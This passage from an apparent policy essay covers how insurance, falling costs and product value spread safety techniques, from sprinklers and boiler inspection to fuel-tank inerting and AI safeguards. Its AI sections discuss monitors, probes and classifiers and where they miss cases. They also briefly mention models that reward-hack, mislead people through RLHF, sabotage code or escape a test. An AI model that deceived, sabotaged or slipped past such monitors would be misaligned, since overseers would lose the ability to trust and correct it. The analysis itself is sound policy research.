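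Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A mill owner with full cover loses little if the mill burns down, and may stop paying for a night watchman. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care moral hazard. Insurance helps a safety technique spread only if the insurer encourages care more than the cover discourages it.

### The insurer's tools

An insurer can inspect its clients and charge the careful ones less. It can leave part of each loss with the client, usually through a deductible, a fixed sum that the client pays first. It can also require a technique as a condition of cover and refuse to pay a claim if the client didn't use it.

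Refusing to insure an activity at all can work almost like a ban. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports admit only tankers that carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

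Insurers also pay for research and lobby for laws. American car insurers rated how well cars protect people in a crash long before the federal regulator did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. An insurer with millions of policies gains from every injury it prevents, so it has much more reason to fund crash tests than a single driver does.

### How large a discount must be

Suppose a factory buys $10 million of fire insurance and has a 1 percent chance each year of burning down. The insurer expects to pay out $100,000 a year, adds 25 percent for expenses and profit, and charges $125,000. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would cut the chance of a fire to 0.4 percent. The insurer would then expect to pay out $40,000 a year and could charge $50,000 with the same markup. The safeguard pays for itself if the owner gets a discount of at least $30,000, or 24 percent of the premium, and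 the insurer can afford to offer up to $75,000.

Premiums can spread a safeguard only if the insurer knows which clients have it. Suppose half of them do, and the insurer sorts clients into two groups with a questionnaire that sometimes misclassifies them. It sets each group's premium according to that group's average losses. Misclassification narrows the gap between the two premiums, and a firm with the safeguard may still have to pay the higher one.

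| Clients the insurer sorts correctly | Premium for the "safe" group | Premium for the "unsafe" group | Average saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
| 90% | $57,500 | $117,500 | $48,000 |
| 80% | $65,000 | $110,000 | $27,000 |
| 50% (a guess) | $87,500 | $87,500 | $0 |

If the insurer can tell with 80 percent accuracy whether a firm has the safeguard, having it raises the firm's chance of the lower premium from 20 to 80 percent. That increase is worth 60 percent of the $45,000 difference between the premiums, or $27,000, which is less than the $30,000 the safeguard costs. If the insurer can only guess, a firm that removes the safeguard saves $30,000 and pays the same premium as before. Once every firm has removed it, each pays $125,000, although the safeguard and the lower premium together would have cost each firm $80,000.

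If the insurer makes the safeguard a condition of cover, it doesn't need to offer a discount, but it still has to check that clients comply.

### When insurers outweigh moral hazard

In December 2025, Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, described the conditions under which insurance is likely to reduce harm on balance. Firms must be taking too little care before they are insured, because of limited assets, competition or overconfidence. The insurer must also find it worthwhile to make its clients safer.

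How hard insurers work to prevent losses depends partly on the size of the policy. One large policy gets more attention than many small ones with the same total value, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share. Insurers also try harder when a single loss could ruin them, because they can't rely on learning from claims. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution seems to have done little good and sometimes harm, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills seems to have made firms more careful. Trout doesn't estimate how large these effects are.

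Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One of their arguments is that competition leads insurers to invest less in safety than their clients' losses would justify, because if an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that client a cheaper policy. Trout accepts this argument and therefore prefers either a single specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own.

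Another weakness of liability insurance is that an insurer can reduce what its clients owe without reducing the harm they do. Where courts judge negligence by industry custom, an insurer that covers a whole industry may oppose a better technique, as the table-saw makers allegedly did. Trout concludes that such an insurer will help the laggards catch up but may not want the leaders to go further.

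### Sprinklers in the New England mills

In the 1820s the textile manufacturer Zachariah Allen built a Rhode Island mill with unusually good protection against fire. He asked for a lower premium, but the insurer charged all cotton mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded their own company, the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company, which accepted only well-protected mills. Members paid a premium in advance and got back whatever the company had not spent on claims and expenses, so each gained when the others had fewer fires. Several more factory mutuals followed, and they shared large risks and inspections.

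Some mills already had perforated pipes under the ceiling, but someone had to turn on the water, which then soaked the whole room. In 1874 Henry Parmelee, a piano manufacturer in Connecticut, installed sprinklers that opened automatically when the heat of a fire melted a solder seal, releasing water only where it was needed. Frederick Grinnell patented a more sensitive version in 1881.

The factory mutuals' engineers tested rival sprinklers in the mid-1880s and advised members which to buy. The mutuals also investigated their members' fires and found a large difference in losses between mills with and without sprinklers. By about 1900 sprinklers were standard in the mills they insured. If the tests count as the start of the insurers' campaign, the waiting time was about ten years from Parmelee's installation, or about three from Grinnell's improved version. The response time was at most about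 fifteen years.

The mutuals chose careful owners, who would probably have had fewer fires anyway, so the mutuals' low losses overstate what sprinklers achieved. But there is good evidence that premiums mattered to buyers. When Parmelee's brother George tried to sell the sprinkler to English cotton mills in the early 1880s, he found that owners wanted a lower premium before they would pay for it.

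Competition helped spread the technique in this case. Investor-owned insurers were losing the best mills to the mutuals, and in 1890 a group of them formed an association to offer factories a similar service. But insurers disagreed about how to install the pipes, and by 1895 there were nine standards within a hundred miles of Boston. The next year, insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), partly to agree on a single standard. CSIS notes that state and local governments have since written many NFPA model codes into law, so an insurer's condition could eventually become a legal requirement.

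### Boiler inspection

Steam boilers in the nineteenth century often exploded because of corrosion, cracks or faulty safety valves. On 27 April 1865 boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

Hartford sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined a boiler inside and out before the company insured it, and returned regularly. An owner who ignored their advice could lose coverage. For decades the company spent more on inspections than on claims, which made sense because one explosion could cost far more than many inspections. Its engineers also learned which designs failed and published specifications for safer ones.

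These inspections protected the company's clients, but most American boilers belonged to owners it did not insure. By one common estimate, around 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910. In March 1905, an old boiler with a hidden crack exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914 with help from Hartford's engineers. Insurers had developed much of the knowledge, but laws were needed to reach owners who had not bought a policy.

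The factory mutuals had fairly few clients. Hartford had many more, but their boilers were much alike, so both could apply lessons from one loss to the next client. Their engineers could check a safeguard by looking at it. Fires and explosions were obvious and the damage was easy to value, so the insurers soon knew whether their advice worked. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective.

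### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and data theft, had few of these advantages. They began in the late 1990s with narrow policies. They had little data because most victims didn't have to report an attack unless it exposed personal information. Attackers also changed their methods, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers assessed clients with long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its defences. They therefore based most premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. A closer inspection would have annoyed clients, who could switch to a less demanding insurer.

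This was profitable for the insurers for years. In 2017 they paid out 32 percent of their premiums in claims, even though two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record happened that year. They competed on price and breadth of cover, a condition the industry calls a soft market.

Insurance claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand money to release it, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums and began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Businesses had been able to buy it since the 1980s. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Some also scan their clients' systems continuously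 instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

The insurers' losses as a share of premiums later returned to their earlier level, and so did premiums. Trout attributes the surge in claims largely to the pandemic and considers the market as a whole well priced. But these figures can't show how much the new login requirement helped, because attackers also changed their behaviour and insurers had rewritten many policies.

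Insurers often don't know which safeguards a victim had. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes keep this information out of the records, in case someone sues the client. This may save the insurer money, but it prevents other clients from learning what went wrong.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI. Many incidents will stay secret, few insurers have staff who can assess a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Trout replies that AI is easier to study in some ways, because testers can attack a model cheaply to see how it fails. Trout also argues that crude premiums can help. If a premium rises with how much a company uses AI, expanding costs more. This could slow a reckless company, but it wouldn't give it a reason to choose one safeguard over another.

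### The market for AI cover in late 2026

So far, large insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers have filed to exclude AI from business policies, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a lawyer's allegation might be enough to remove cover. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, saying that most companies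 haven't bought a policy specifically for AI.

Many older policies don't mention AI at all. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds that policies explicitly cover some losses, exclude others and leave the rest unclear, which the industry calls "silent" cover. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC and summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk can't reward anyone for reducing it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry call these warnings overblown and see them as a way to sell new policies, and AIUC does sell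 such policies.

Specialist cover exists, but the amounts are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires clients to meet AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. This resembles Hartford's combination of inspection and cover. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. It had to obtain AIUC-1 certification, but it is unclear how much it changed its practices to qualify.

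Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for their largest risks. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In that filing, prepared for selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warns that the cost of a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

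Large technology companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing this. A captive can help a company organise its finances, but it has little power to make its parent adopt a safeguard.

There seems to be no public example of an insurer persuading a frontier developer to adopt monitoring, outside audits or any other major safeguard. OpenAI extended its monitoring in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in.

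### Why an AI catastrophe is hard to price

Insurers usually start from past losses when they set premiums, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Even ordinary AI losses vary widely, with CSIS's examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer also knows much less than a developer about what a new model can do, and its estimate may be out of date within months.

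Insurers also face the risk that many losses occur together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1 percent chance of a full claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely have to pay more than $200 million. But if all the clients use the same AI model and one defect affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the defect causes claims. The average is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much in reserve.

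Insurers have faced risks like this before. When the first commercial nuclear plants were planned, no insurer would cover them fully. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear liability and offered government support. Under the system that later developed, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, and the government backs both layers.

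American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies, sells the private liability cover. Its staff nuclear engineers inspect plants, and it adjusts each premium to what they find. A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers other losses, such as damage to the plants themselves. In the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Trout says this was within the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of once in 20,000 reactor-years.

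Trout thinks insurers can price a rare catastrophe reasonably well once they know they are covering it, but do badly with dangers they have overlooked, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long pandemic lockdowns. Trout also credits nuclear insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents. Their share is hard to determine because the federal regulator and INPO, the industry's own inspection body, were also overseeing the same plants.

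CSIS points out that nuclear power is easier to insure than AI in one respect. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, whereas a single AI model may be running in thousands of businesses. This difference is a serious objection to copying the nuclear insurance system for every AI loss. The objection matters less for accidents inside a frontier developer, such as agents escaping from a test, because there are only a few such companies and an insurer could inspect them.

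### The proposal for a compulsory mutual

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier. They would have to carry at least $2 billion in cover for specified catastrophes, including biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They couldn't use captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure), and the insurer would need a strong financial rating. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it could force insurance companies to provide the cover together, at a higher price.

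Trout thinks insurance must be compulsory because overconfident companies buy too little of it. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of such cover. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, though a mutual should be cheaper. Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover beyond about $500 million, so the plan needs a new institution.

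One objection is that a mutual with half a dozen members can't spread risk very well. Trout agrees that pooling works badly for catastrophes and expects the benefit to come from inspection and research instead. For that, the mutual has to understand its members' technology, but most of the experts work for those members. Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done. These engineers would know what to look for, though they might share their employers' optimism. The members would also be fierce competitors and may not want to show one another how their models work.

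The size of the cover is another limit, because an insurer, like a developer with capped liability, has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. The AIUC-led report suggests a larger system modelled on nuclear insurance, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the companies are liable for the harm. Under the strict liability that Trout favours, insurers couldn't save money by arguing over fault. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability in general because many victims already have health insurance, so consumers would pay for the same injury twice, through their own premiums and through higher prices. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than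 for disasters that ordinary policies exclude.

Others doubt that the government needs to step in at all. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risks. That may well be true of routine losses, but after more than twenty years, cyber insurers still exclude or limit many catastrophes. There is also a danger that governments would leave safety to the mutual and never build their own expertise. Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other, as they did when car insurers lobbied for airbags.

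CSIS recommends starting with a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations that verify how companies use AI. These would help insurers tell safe clients from unsafe ones. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a voluntary trial of such verifiers from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS report.

A mutual insurer could make monitoring of AI agents a condition of cover fairly soon, much as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Its inspectors could use the tests that developers already run with planted records. It couldn't yet set a similar condition for scalable oversight, but it could pay for research on it and share the results with every member. Developers have less reason to fund this research alone, since their competitors would benefit without paying.

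## Falling cost: when a rejected technique becomes affordable

An insurer's discount makes a safeguard cheaper to own. If the safeguard itself becomes cheaper or starts to earn money, a firm may adopt it without pressure from an insurer, a court or a regulator.

A lower price can lead to adoption in two ways, because firms and regulators count different benefits. Suppose a safeguard saves its owner $40 a year and spares other people $80 of harm. At $150 a year, nobody has a good reason to want it. At $100, a regulator can justify requiring it because the total benefit is $120, but a firm that counts only its own savings won't buy it. Below $40, firms buy it without being required to. Some railroads did this with air brakes to run faster trains, and many websites did it with encryption once it was free.

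American agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and a presidential order tells them to adopt a rule only if they find that its benefits justify its costs. A fall in price can therefore lead an agency to require a safety technique it once rejected, even if the danger is no greater than before.

### Inerting airliner fuel tanks

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Its centre fuel tank was almost empty, and the air above the remaining fuel was full of warm, flammable vapour. Investigators concluded that this vapour had exploded but never established for certain what ignited it. They thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage along the fuel gauge's wires.

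Until then, regulators had tried to prevent such explosions by keeping sparks out of fuel tanks. Inerting makes a spark harmless by replacing much of the oxygen in the tank with a gas such as nitrogen. Air forces have used it since the Second World War (Werfelman, 2006, *Blast-free fuel tanks*), but their systems were too heavy, complex and expensive for airliners.

In December 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to act against flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA turned to two working groups of manufacturers, airlines, pilots and regulators. The first group estimated that onboard inerting would cost at least $20 billion over ten years, while the explosions it was meant to prevent would cost about $2 billion. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) therefore recommended looking for something cheaper.

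Three years later, the second group found no system cheap enough. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) estimated that the cheapest system would cost $9.9 billion for the world's airliners between 2005 and 2020 and bring benefits of $257 million, or $38.50 in costs for every dollar of benefit. The group assumed that other measures, mainly the FAA's newly ordered search for possible sources of sparks, would prevent 75 percent of explosions. Even if those measures had prevented none, the benefits of inerting would only have quadrupled to about $1 billion. A higher estimate of the accident rate could not have closed that gap, so inerting could become worthwhile only if its cost fell.

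The cost of fuel-tank inerting fell largely because FAA engineers questioned a military specification. Air forces kept the oxygen in a tank below about 9 percent because their aircraft had to survive enemy fire. The FAA's tests showed that 12 percent was low enough to stop an electrical spark from igniting the vapour. A system that needed less nitrogen could be much smaller, and the prototype weighed under 200 pounds, about a tenth as much as a typical military system, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Safer Fuel Tanks*.

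The system takes hot compressed air from the engines, cools it, filters it and pushes it through bundles of hollow fibres, each about as wide as a human hair. Oxygen escapes through the fibre walls and leaves the aircraft. Nearly pure nitrogen flows out of the far end into the tank. During descent, when outside air enters the tank, the system supplies nitrogen faster.

The FAA tested the prototype in 2002. In 2005 it certified Boeing's version and proposed a rule. It estimated that a retrofit would cost $140,000 to $225,000 per aircraft. The price was lower partly because of the TWA 800 accident, which had prompted the FAA to do this research.

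### The FAA's calculation

The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), the final rule, sets out the costs and benefits for the American fleet up to 2042. In simple form, the calculation for passenger aircraft has four steps:

1. The aircraft would fly 364 million hours. At one explosion per 100 million hours, that makes 3.64 explosions.
2. Other measures would prevent half of them, which leaves 1.82.
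3. Some aircraft would fly for years before their owners fitted the system, so the rule would prevent 1.52.
4. Each explosion would cost society about $1 billion, including the deaths, the aircraft and the drop in air travel afterwards. The benefit is therefore about $1.5 billion.

Equipment, fuel and maintenance would cost about $2.2 billion, including the cost for a small number of cargo aircraft. Many of the costs come early and many of the benefits decades later, so the FAA discounted future amounts by 7 percent a year. That left benefits of $657 million and costs of $1,012 million. Costs still exceeded benefits, at about $1.50 for every dollar of benefit, but by far less than in 2001.

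Airlines and manufacturers objected mainly to the second step. The Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, argued that other measures would prevent 90 percent of explosions, and Airbus put the figure at 75 to 90 percent. The result depends heavily on this figure. The last row below extends the FAA's figures to the airlines' estimate.

| Explosions that other measures prevent | Benefits of inerting | Costs | Net result |
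|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $989 million | $1,012 million | –$23 million |
| 50% | $657 million | $1,012 million | –$355 million |
| 75% | $330 million | $1,012 million | –$682 million |
| 90% | about $130 million | $1,012 million | about –$880 million |

Under the airlines' assumption, the rule would prevent only about 0.3 explosions in more than thirty years. The FAA replied that possible sources of sparks kept turning up after manufacturers had finished looking for them. One was a screw in an Airbus fuel pump that could work loose and fall into the electrical windings. This supports the FAA's view that the search had missed a lot, but it can't show whether the right figure was 50 percent or 75 percent.

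The benefits exceeded the costs only if other measures prevented as few as 25 percent of explosions and the FAA also valued each life more highly or discounted the future less. The FAA adopted the rule anyway, arguing that there was a 23 to 26 percent chance that the benefits would exceed the costs, because preventing one in-flight explosion within the first few years could pay for the whole programme. This is a weak argument, since the average estimate of the benefits already includes those cases. The FAA seems to have decided that avoiding a disaster it considered "virtually certain" was worth more than its own estimate of the benefits. It could hardly have made that choice if the rule had cost $38.50 for every dollar of benefit.

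The rule was still necessary after the system became cheaper. Boeing planned to install the system on all new aircraft, but the FAA feared that airlines would switch it off. An airline could save about half of the discounted cost by not using the system, because that half was for fuel, maintenance and replacement parts.

Airlines had to retrofit half of their affected passenger aircraft by 26 December 2014 and the rest by 26 December 2017, according to the FAA's *Compliance Plans for Retrofit of Flammability Reduction Means*. Airlines that cooled parked aircraft with air from the terminal could take an extra year. Boeing missed its own deadline for telling airlines how to install the equipment, and the FAA proposed a $13.57 million fine, according to Newsday's *Flight 800 fixes still needed*. The waiting time from the prototype to the rule was about six years, and the response time was about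 nine years if airlines met the final deadline.

### Train protection in Britain

In Britain, the government rejected an expensive technique and later required a cheaper substitute. In December 1988, a signal wiring fault caused a train collision near Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people. The following March, trains passed red signals at Purley and Bellgrove, and more people died. The Clapham inquiry expanded to cover such accidents and recommended automatic train protection, which continuously monitors a train's speed and brakes if the driver doesn't.

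British Rail tried out two European systems. They worked, but they were expensive and difficult to fit to existing trains. In 1994 British Rail estimated the net cost for the whole network at about £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996), the parliamentary record. The transport secretary rejected the plan in March 1995. He explained that the accidents it would prevent caused only about 3 percent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that other safety measures would save more lives for the same money (Hansard, 1995).

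Engineers then designed the Train Protection and Warning System to a cost target. Its transmitters lie between the rails. At a protected red signal, two of them side by side make any passing train brake. Two more, set some distance apart before the signal, check the train's speed. The first starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second before the time runs out. The equipment on the train fits into the space of an older warning device and uses that device's connection to the brakes. Rail Engineer's *TPWS a retrospective* (2024) notes that staff could install it in one night, so the train didn't have to miss a day of service.

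Research at the time suggested that the cheaper system would avoid about 70 percent of the harm from trains passing red signals. In 2000 the industry expected it to cost about £330 million, against £2 billion for full protection (Hansard, 2000). If full protection would have prevented all of the harm, the first 70 percent would have cost less than £5 million per percentage point, and the remaining 30 percent about £56 million per point. A regulator who compares the harm prevented by each extra pound will choose the cheaper system, even though full protection would save more lives.

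The government published the regulations in August 1999. According to Railway Gazette (1999), they required the system on all trains and on 30 to 40 percent of signals by 1 January 2004. That October a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London, and 31 people died. A public inquiry reconsidered full protection but kept the cheaper system because it would be ready much sooner. By 2003 all trains and more than 12,000 signals had the system, according to APM's *The Train Protection and Warning System*. The response time was just over four years.

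Britain has so far given up less safety than expected. Before 1999, trains passing red signals led to a fatal accident about every 15 months. Rail Engineer reports that no death or serious injury since then has been caused mainly by a driver's mistake in responding to a signal. Better driver training and signal design are part of the reason. But there have been near misses, and the system is still weaker than full protection. It checks speed only at certain points, covers only some signals and enforces speed limits poorly. If a transmitter fails, a train can pass without braking.

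The substitute has also lasted much longer than planned. The inquiry wanted a full European system on the main lines by 2008, but it was still far from complete in 2024. The industry's TPWS Strategy Group has planned for another 25 to 35 years of use. A cheap safeguard weakens the case for a better one, because the better one can then prevent only the accidents that the cheap one doesn't. Airlines made the same argument when they said that removing sources of sparks left little risk for inerting to reduce.

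Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, finds that legal and political pressure often leads railways to adopt safety measures whose costs far exceed their measured benefits. Train protection is the best-documented example.

### What safeguards cost an AI developer

An AI safeguard has no weight and needs no hangar, but it can impose four costs:

- Computing power. A second model that checks the first one's work needs chips that could otherwise serve customers or train new models.
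- Delay. If an agent takes 200 actions and waits two seconds for a check before each, the task takes nearly seven minutes longer.
- Refusals. A filter that blocks harmless requests annoys customers, who may move to a competitor.
- Staff time. People have to investigate alarms, including false ones.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example of falling cost. These are AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. An early version resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

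The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cut the success rate of attacks in an automated test from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It needed 23.7 percent more computing and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that needs only about 1 percent more computing and refuses about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. With 100 million harmless requests a day, the newer version would wrongly refuse about 50,000, while the earlier one would have added about 380,000 refusals to those the model already made.

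Most of the saving came from running the stronger, more expensive check only on suspicious exchanges. A probe screens all traffic to find them. The probe is a small program that looks for patterns in the numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing.

The cost in daily use may be higher than in the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that such classifiers made up close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some of the company's models. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out. Cost alone doesn't explain why Anthropic adopted them. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when its safety framework called for stronger protection against misuse, and it was still cutting their cost months later.

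Companies now use other cheap monitors too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers report that their work helped the company deploy probes against misuse in Gemini. OpenAI uses its reasoning monitors. Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), though Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

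A regulator has no accident rate for AI catastrophes, so it can't repeat the FAA's calculation, but it can work out how much a safeguard would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models and fears a disaster that would cost society $100 billion. A safeguard that adds 1 percent to the running cost costs $100 million a year, so it is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. One that adds 23.7 percent has to cut it by about 2.4 points, which is much harder to believe, so a low cost matters even more when nobody can measure the benefit.

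### Why cheaper computing is not enough

Computing keeps getting cheaper, but this lowers the cost of the work as well as the cost of overseeing it, so oversight does not become more affordable relative to the work. Suppose a large model does a task for $10 and a smaller model checks it for $1, so oversight adds 10 percent. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the task costs $1 and the check 10 cents, which is still 10 percent. The developer will probably spend the saving on running more agents, which would bring its oversight bill back to where it started.

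The share depends on how large the checking model is compared with the working model, how much it has to read and think, and how many tasks it checks. Here the large model's work costs $10 in each case:

| Method of checking | Cost of checking | Addition to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Small model checks everything | $1.00 | 10% |
| Model half as expensive as the large one checks everything | $5.00 | 50% |
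| Equally large model checks everything | $10.00 | 100% |
| Probe screens everything, and an equally large model checks the most suspicious 5% | $0.51 | 5.1% |

The probe in the last row costs one cent per task, and the large checker costs an average of 50 cents. This method is cheaper than using the small model throughout, and it uses the strongest checker for the most suspicious cases. But the large checker never reviews the cases that the probe misses.

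Progress in AI can raise or lower the relative cost of oversight. If a small model remains good enough to check a much larger one, oversight gets relatively cheaper as small models improve. If the large model's work becomes too subtle for the small one to check, the developer has to use a more expensive checker from further down the table. Debate, for example, may need two copies of a strong model to argue at length, which could cost more than the original task.

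Human time is harder to save. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, people must review 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, that takes about 21 full-time reviewers. When cheaper computing lets the developer run ten times as many tasks, it needs about 210 reviewers, unless the monitor improves or another model takes over part of the review.

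### Safeguards that improve the product

Some safety techniques spread because customers like the result. Training with human feedback is the clearest case in AI. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on AI safety, wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

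*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed the method's commercial value. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. The trained models also produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released chatbots trained with human feedback, although no law required them to use it.

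A technique that spreads for commercial reasons also develops to suit customers. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people like, which is how OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right, without making it better at the task. Scalable oversight is supposed to catch such answers.

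Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, once looked likely to spread in the same way. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used one to choose among many attempts at competition mathematics problems. It picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for a model that judged only final answers. But in its report on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed the method among its unsuccessful attempts, because its limited advantages did not justify the extra computing. DeepSeek got strong results by rewarding correct final answers instead. A developer that adopts oversight only to improve its product can drop it when a method that needs less computing works as well.

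Automated code review has better prospects. Mistakes in AI-written code are expensive, so a model that finds them can pay for itself. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a reviewer that the company uses internally and offers to customers. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some faults in order to reduce false alarms, because programmers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time. That trade-off is sensible for ordinary bugs, but an AI developer might accept many more false alarms to catch deliberate sabotage by a model. Customers have little reason to pay for a reviewer tuned that way.

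Debate could become commercially useful if it reliably reduces reward hacking, as one early experiment suggests. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks wastes compute and disappoints customers, so its developer would gain directly from preventing this. The benefit would have to exceed the cost of training with debate, and nobody has yet shown that it does for a frontier model.

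## Internal champions: people who push a technique through

A cheaper safeguard still needs somebody to propose it, and most people in a large organisation have other work to do. A champion takes on that job and risks their own reputation on the result. The idea goes back to Donald Schön's article *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), which examined why inventors struggled to sell radically new products to the American military and to large companies. Schön concluded that radical ideas fail without a champion.

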